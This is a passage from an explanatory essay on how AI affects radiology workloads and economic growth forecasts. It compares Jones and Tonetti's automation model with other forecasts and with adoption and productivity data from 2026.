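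AI could have had the same effect only if it had made reading much faster, and there is little sign that it has. In Britain, 75% of radiology departments use AI, but only one in five says it has reduced the workload. Among those using it to interpret images, nearly three quarters report no effect on workload. In the United States, a 2024 investigation estimated that 48% of radiologists used AI at all, often for only a small part of their work. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says AI tools can even slow radiologists down, because somebody has to check every finding the tools flag.

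The better explanation so far is that AI is widely installed but does little of the reading. Demand has grown for other reasons, including an ageing population, wider insurance coverage in the United States and British treatment guidelines that call for more scans. AI may also have added to demand by speeding up scanning. It can produce a good MRI image from fewer measurements, so a machine can scan more patients a day, and each scan then has to wait for a radiologist to read it.

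The lung-clot study may be an exception. The number of scans rose 16%, while the number each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. But reading speed stayed about the same, so radiologists may have read more of these scans and fewer of other kinds.

In Britain, the number of complex scans has grown by 5.9% a year and the number of radiologists by 3.9%. If AI cut the time per scan by even 10%, it would offset about five and a half years of that difference in growth. The College thinks AI's most promising use is helping to draft reports, but few departments have tools for this. Rad AI, an American company that sells such a tool, says the tool saves radiologists nearly an hour per shift.

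### Reading without a doctor

The United States already allows AI to make one kind of diagnosis from images without a doctor. The software, IDx-DR, checks photographs of the back of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. It may be used only on adults who have never been diagnosed with this damage, and it must reject poor photographs and refer those patients to a specialist. If a clinic has followed the instructions, the maker compensates it for harm caused by the software's errors.

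To do the same for X-rays or CT scans, developers would have to show that their software recognises images it can't handle and works at hospitals outside its training data. Insurers or manufacturers would have to accept liability, and public programmes would have to pay for readings without a doctor. For most scans, the software would also have to check for far more than one disease.

Breast screening is closer to meeting these conditions because it involves answering a single question. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (range 93% to 104%).

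Sweden could, for example, keep two radiologists for scans with a score of 10 and let AI clear the rest. Readings per 1,000 women would fall from about 1,120 under MASAI's design to about 230. At the detection rates above, screening would miss roughly 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women that radiologists now find in the low-scoring scans, or 0.4 with the newer version of the software. Screening would still find more cancers than two radiologists without AI, provided the AI kept helping them as much on the remaining scans. But those radiologists would rarely see an ordinary mammogram. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, warns that people can't safely hand over a task unless they know it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

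## Forecasts of economic growth with bottlenecks

Hospitals still compete for radiologists ten years after Hinton's prediction, although AI now reads some scans better than most radiologists. To forecast growth, economists have to guess how fast machines will take over such tasks across all industries, and whether people will always have to do some of them. Published forecasts of AI's effect range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra annual growth to total annual growth of 30% or more.

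### What Jones and Tonetti's model automates

Jones and Tonetti, whose formula for infinitely productive software appeared at the start, give the most detailed forecast that accounts for bottlenecks. In their full model, firms give each task to a machine or a person, whichever costs less. Machines improve faster than people, so firms switch more and more tasks to machines.

Switching a job from a person to a machine brings no immediate gain, because the two cost the same on the day of the switch, but the gain builds up afterwards. If both would do a job for $100 today and the machine's productivity grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than the person's, in ten years the machine will cost about $70 for every $100 a person would cost.

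Machines improve because of research, which the model describes as

$$\frac{dQ}{dt}=q\,R\,Q^{-2}$$

where Q is the stock of ideas, R is the output spent on research and q is a constant. The exponent of −2 makes ideas harder to find over time. When the stock of ideas has doubled, the same spending produces only a quarter as many new ones. But new ideas also improve machines, which then take over more tasks and raise output, and higher output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel.

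Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model in two ways. In the first, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American private business since 1950. The second applies the computer industry's gap of 9.5 points to the whole economy. In both, people get 0.5% better at each task every year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. The table compares their March paper with the slides Jones showed in May.

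| | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private business: income per person above trend in 2040 | 3% | 4% |
| Private business: income per person above trend in 2060 | 13% | 15% |
| Computers: growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Computers: growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Computers: income per person in 2050, relative to trend | 7.4 times | 23.5 times |

The trend is America's usual growth of about 2% a year. In the March version of the private business case, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In the computer case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The equations stop making sense at that point. Land, energy or something else the model leaves out would become scarce first.

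The computer case's simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the real rate. On that path, American income per person would be nearly a fifth above its trend in 2026, which it isn't. The case is therefore more useful for its duration, roughly 40 years from when all machines begin to improve as fast as computers have, than for its dates. If that improvement began in 2030, growth would approach 10% around 2050.

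### Tasks that always need people

Jones and Tonetti give each calibration three possible endings: machines eventually do everything, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the share left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the private business case, growth figures for the next 75 years would be indistinguishable under all three. After that, they diverge. Full automation leads to explosive growth, but if people keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, a quarter of today's rate, because nothing else can improve the tasks that limit output.

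The paper also considers an economy where people keep 5% of tasks. The ceiling mentioned earlier, a 3.6-fold rise in output, assumes that workers stay where they are. In the full model they move to the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in 2023 people still did 19% of tasks and capital earned 42% of income. If machines then became infinitely productive at everything except the last 5%, their equations imply that output per person would rise by a factor of

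$$\left(\frac{0.19}{0.05}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}\times\left(\frac{1}{1-0.42}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}\approx 8.5$$

at σ = 0.3. The left-hand factor, 6.7, comes from concentrating the same workforce on about a quarter as many tasks. The other, 1.3, comes from machines no longer being scarce. With 3% of tasks left, the total is about 18. Both figures assume that people are equally good at all the tasks they still do, so a real economy would gain less.

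An 8.5-fold rise spread over a century adds about 2.2% a year, while the same rise in 20 years would mean growth of 11% a year. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* makes this argument with a different model, finding that partial automation could produce decades of double-digit growth before the remaining tasks slow the economy down. Jones and Tonetti's equations allow something similar if automation is fast enough, so the disagreement is mostly about its pace.

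Growth also depends on which tasks are left for people. Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, separates bottleneck work, which is necessary for continued growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. In his model, computers eventually take over all the bottleneck work, and output grows as fast as computing power even if people keep doing some supplementary work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of lasting human work include both kinds. A shortage of people to rewire buildings would make it hard for the economy to expand, but power stations could still be built even if footballers never became more productive.

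Human services could still slow measured growth through the Baumol effect. If people insist on live football and human nurses, total measured output could grow slowly while factories and research keep expanding quickly.

### How sensitive the results are

ChatGPT's estimates of past automation imply that people did 67% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 19% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. ChatGPT listed essential tasks and judged how far machines had taken over each one in successive decades. Its instructions allowed only tasks that existed in 1950, so the estimates exclude kinds of work that appeared later. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to find out how much the answers vary, but this would not reveal a bias that ChatGPT repeats every time.

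Automation speeds up growth in the model because it concentrates human effort. Each time the share of tasks that people do halves, output per person rises about 2.7-fold at σ = 0.3. At 1.7% a year, halving takes 41 years, so automation contributes about 2.4% growth a year. Whether the flywheel can run away depends roughly on

$$\Phi\approx\frac{0.5+\dfrac{x}{1-\sigma}}{3}$$

where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The 0.5 is the yearly improvement in people, and the 3 is the growth of total output, which pays for research. If Φ is above 1, growth in research spending produces more than its own rate of growth in return, and the economy eventually explodes. Below 1, growth settles at a constant rate. The table applies the formula to other assumptions, for the case where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero.

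| Assumption | Φ, private business | Φ, computers |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| σ = 0.3 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.30 | 2.83 |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 0.57 | 1.12 |

In the computer case, growth explodes in every row. The private business case is very close to the line between explosive growth and growth that settles at a constant rate. The full calibration gives 0.95, which implies that growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, though this would take far more than a century. With σ = 0.5, growth would explode. If ChatGPT overstated automation by a factor of two, long-run growth would be only about 1.3% a year. Because the results vary so much with these assumptions, the private business case is a poor guide to the distant future.

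The inputs have also changed between versions. In January, Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 and put machines' lead over people at 5 points a year or more in every industry they studied, compared with 3 in March. According to Bayesian Investor, a newer version uses a σ of 0.2. Markus' Academy's *Chad Jones & Chris Tonetti on Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February webinar, attributes around half of past growth to automation, while the March paper attributes at least 87% of productivity growth in private business to it.

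The slow start appears in every version. Jones projected that income in 2060 would be 19% above trend in the February version, 13% in the March version and 15% in the May version. If automation continues at roughly its past pace, the next few decades look fairly ordinary in all three.

### Two critics

Critics mostly object to the assumption about pace. Coey points out that Jones and Tonetti treat all ideas as one stock, so an idea for a better AI model has the same effect as one for a better tractor. That leaves out the feedback loops in AI research. He also doubts that the parameters of the research equation will stay the same. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, so ideas might not keep getting harder to find at the old rate.

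Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI, to the people and machines already in the model, but admits that extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. The addition would matter less than it first appears, because machines in the model can already replace people completely in any task where they are cheaper, and a digital worker is another such machine. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do the remaining human tasks sooner than the historical pattern predicts.

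Peter McCluskey, who writes Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fast case. He attributes nearly all of the difference to general-purpose robots, which he expects around 2030. He reads the private business case as implying that they arrive in the 2040s or later. He also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI models that can learn many tasks.

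McCluskey's timetable is consistent with Binder's model of a machine economy if the robots arrive. In that model, energy production grows by about 35% a year during the second doubling, which would begin around 2034 if the transition started in 2030. The 2030 start date is harder to defend. McCluskey relies partly on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and argues that the trend carries over to physical work, but METR measured mainly software tasks, and few humanoid robots do industrial work yet.

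McCluskey's reason for putting little weight on σ applies only to bottlenecks caused by scarce workers. If energy or building permits become the next bottleneck, σ determines how much they hold back the rest of the economy.

### Forecasts outside the model

Daron Acemoglu's forecast is lower than either of Jones and Tonetti's. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimates the gain by multiplying the share of the economy where AI will cut costs by the average saving. He puts the share at roughly 5% within ten years and the saving at about 14%:

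$$0.046\times 0.144\approx 0.7\%$$

Spread over ten years, that is less than 0.1 percentage points of total factor productivity (TFP) growth a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) questioned Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. For that estimate, the product has to be about ten times as large, as it would be if, for example, AI could affect 40% of the economy, firms found it worth using in half of that, and the average saving was 35%.

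Weak links don't explain either figure. For small improvements, σ barely affects the result, because tasks haven't become cheap enough for their share of spending to change much. Acemoglu's forecast is low because he expects AI to do few tasks profitably within ten years and to save little on each. A forecaster who thinks AI agents will take over entire jobs should reject those inputs, whatever they believe about bottlenecks.

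Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) make the opposite case in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. If an economy doubles its workers and machines, it can roughly double its output with the knowledge it already has. The larger economy can also do more research, so output more than doubles. In the past, people did not have more children as their countries grew richer, which broke this loop. AI workers would restore it, because a company can spend its revenue on more of them.

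Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that growth about ten times faster than today's is plausible if AI can replace most human labour, but that high confidence isn't justified. Jones and Tonetti's model contains the same loop, but in it people keep doing some essential tasks for decades, and higher output can't increase the number of people available to do them.

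Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) ties the pace of automation to computing power rather than to historical trends. In the model, investment pays for chips, better chips and algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI takes over more tasks. The income from automation then pays for more investment. Because computing power is growing so fast, a model built this way can predict much faster automation than one based on data since 1950. The weak point of *GATE* is that nobody knows how much computing it takes to automate, say, half of all work. Users of the online version can set such values themselves, so it is more useful for comparing assumptions than for making a single prediction.

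| Forecast | Effect of AI | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.1 points of TFP growth a year | AI cuts costs slightly in about 5% of the economy |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points of TFP growth a year | More tasks or larger savings |
| Jones and Tonetti, private business | 2.5% growth by 2075 | Automation continues at about its past pace |
| Jones and Tonetti, computers | Nearly 10% growth after 20 years | All machines improve like computers |
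| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% growth by 2040 | General-purpose robots by about 2030 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Tenfold faster growth plausible | AI workers replace most labour and multiply with investment |

### Why factories took 40 years to use electricity well

None of these forecasts describes in much detail how firms reorganise. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, and electrification had transformed the American economy about fifty years later, as Conversable Economist reports from Jones's article. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, attributes these delays to the other changes a new technology requires, such as redesigned factories and new ways of organising work.

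In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Many owners who bought an electric motor put it where the engine had been and kept the shaft and belts, so they saved some power but worked much as before.

The larger gain came from giving every machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories. Workers could also stop one machine without stopping the others. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) reports that electric motors drove only a little over half of American factory machinery by about 1920, nearly four decades after the first public power stations opened. Manufacturing productivity surged in the decade that followed.

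An owner whose steam-powered factory still worked had little reason to tear it down. If 5% of factories wear out each year and owners replace only those, half of the factories have the new design after 14 years. This assumes that everyone already knows the best design, which also took years to work out.

Firms may reorganise faster for AI than factories did for electric motors, because most office work needs no new building. If firms replaced 15% of their procedures each year, half would be new after about four years. But some procedures depend on laws, insurance or professional training, so they may change more slowly. The Swedish breast-screening trial saved so much reading because its organisers changed how many doctors looked at each scan. A hospital that buys the same software but keeps two readers for every scan is like the early factory owners who installed electric motors without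 reorganising the work.

The slow spread of ideas between firms may matter even more. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes research by Teresa Fort and colleagues on more than four decades of data from American businesses. They found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to, that these ideas still help those firms grow, and that growth has slowed because of something that affects all firms. EIG suggests that ideas now spread more slowly from the best firms to others. It also mentions two other possible causes, an ageing population and large firms that use political influence to hold off competitors.

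If Fort and colleagues are right, the −2 in Jones and Tonetti's research equation is too pessimistic. That would change their long-run result less than it seems, because the exponent doesn't appear in the formula for Φ above. Slow adoption would matter more, because Jones and Tonetti's model assumes that every firm can use a new idea at once. If most firms take many years to adopt what the leaders do, a large increase in new ideas from AI would raise output even more slowly than the private business case suggests.

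### What the figures show in late 2026

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American output per hour grew by roughly 2% to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. AI may have contributed, but productivity growth has also picked up for a year or two without it. Growth in both years was below the computer case, in which it would already have passed 5%.

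National productivity figures can't yet distinguish the more modest forecasts. If productivity growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, it would take about 12 years of data to detect Aghion and Bunel's extra 0.7 points and more than 500 years to detect Acemoglu's 0.1. That is too long to confirm Acemoglu's forecast from these figures, though a few years of very fast growth could refute it.

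Adoption is easier to track because the Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the share kept rising at that rate, 6 points a year, half of firms would be using AI around early 2031. The survey counts a firm as a user even if it uses AI very little. If the firms that use AI produced 22% of output, their costs would have to fall by an additional 3.2% a year to add 0.7 points to growth in the whole economy. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so users probably produce more than 22% of output and would need a smaller reduction in costs.

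McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. We would expect this if most firms had adopted AI without reorganizing their work around it. But profits are an imperfect measure of productivity, because when competing firms all cut their costs, they often have to cut their prices too. Customers then get the gain, and profits hardly change.

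A new data centre counts as investment in GDP while it is being built, whether or not the AI it runs ever makes anyone more productive. Fast growth during a construction boom is therefore weak evidence for any of these models, and productivity after the boom will be more informative.

Surveys of experts fall between the extremes. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which includes economists as well as AI researchers, gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute thinks its median expert has been underestimating AI progress.

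The table below puts such dates and the growth models on the same scale. It starts from Jones and Tonetti's estimate that people did 19% of tasks in 2023 and assumes a constant pace after that. For the survey, it assumes that half of those tasks are cognitive and that firms hand all the cognitive ones to AI by 2050.

| Assumption | Remaining human tasks automated each year | Tasks left to people in 2050 |
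|---|---|---|
| Past pace in private business | 1.7% | 12% |
| All cognitive tasks by 2050 (survey median) | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| Past pace in computers | 4% | 6% |
| All but 1% of tasks by 2030 (close to McCluskey's view) | 34% | Almost none |

On this rough scale, automation would have to proceed only about one and a half times as fast as in the past to meet the survey's median date, and 20 times as fast to meet McCluskey's. Experts who predict 2050 can therefore expect fairly modest growth until then without contradicting themselves. The comparison would change if AI took over most cognitive work well before it met the survey's demanding definition.

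### When one bottleneck gives way

When one bottleneck eases, a forecaster also has to revise the estimated gains from easing the others. Take an economy where cognitive work, physical work, and capital and land each earn a third of income, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.3. If AI makes cognitive work ten times as productive, output rises by 19%. If robots then make physical work ten times as productive, output rises by a further 34%. The robots would have added only 19% if they had come first, but the gain in cognitive work has raised physical work's share of income from a third to a half.

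After both improvements, capital and land account for about 99% of spending, and making AI or robots still better at the same tasks would add almost nothing to output. Each time a bottleneck eases, forecasters should expect less from further progress on it and more from progress on whatever is now scarcest. Forecasts that extend the growth that followed the last breakthrough will usually be wrong.

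Different developments also change different parts of a forecast. If Texas connected data centres to the grid a year earlier than planned, computing would arrive about a year sooner. This would bring forward the dates in a forecast that depends on computing, but would not change its eventual growth rate. A robot hand that worked for years without repair would raise the pace of automation. A law that let software clear a mammogram without a doctor would reduce the share of tasks that people must always do.

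The pace of automation has by far the largest effect on Φ. Raising x from 1.7% to 2.7% a year increases Φ for private business from 0.98, just below the dividing line, to 1.45, well above it. Connecting the Texan data centres a year early would not change Φ.

GDP will be a late signal, since very different futures can produce nearly the same growth for decades. Jones argues that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Computers' share of national income, which has fallen since about 2000, may give an earlier signal. If the share rose for ten years or more during the AI boom, it would probably mean that machines were taking over tasks fast enough to outweigh the effect of their falling prices, or that σ was higher than 0.3. Either would be a reason to raise a forecast based on the private business case.
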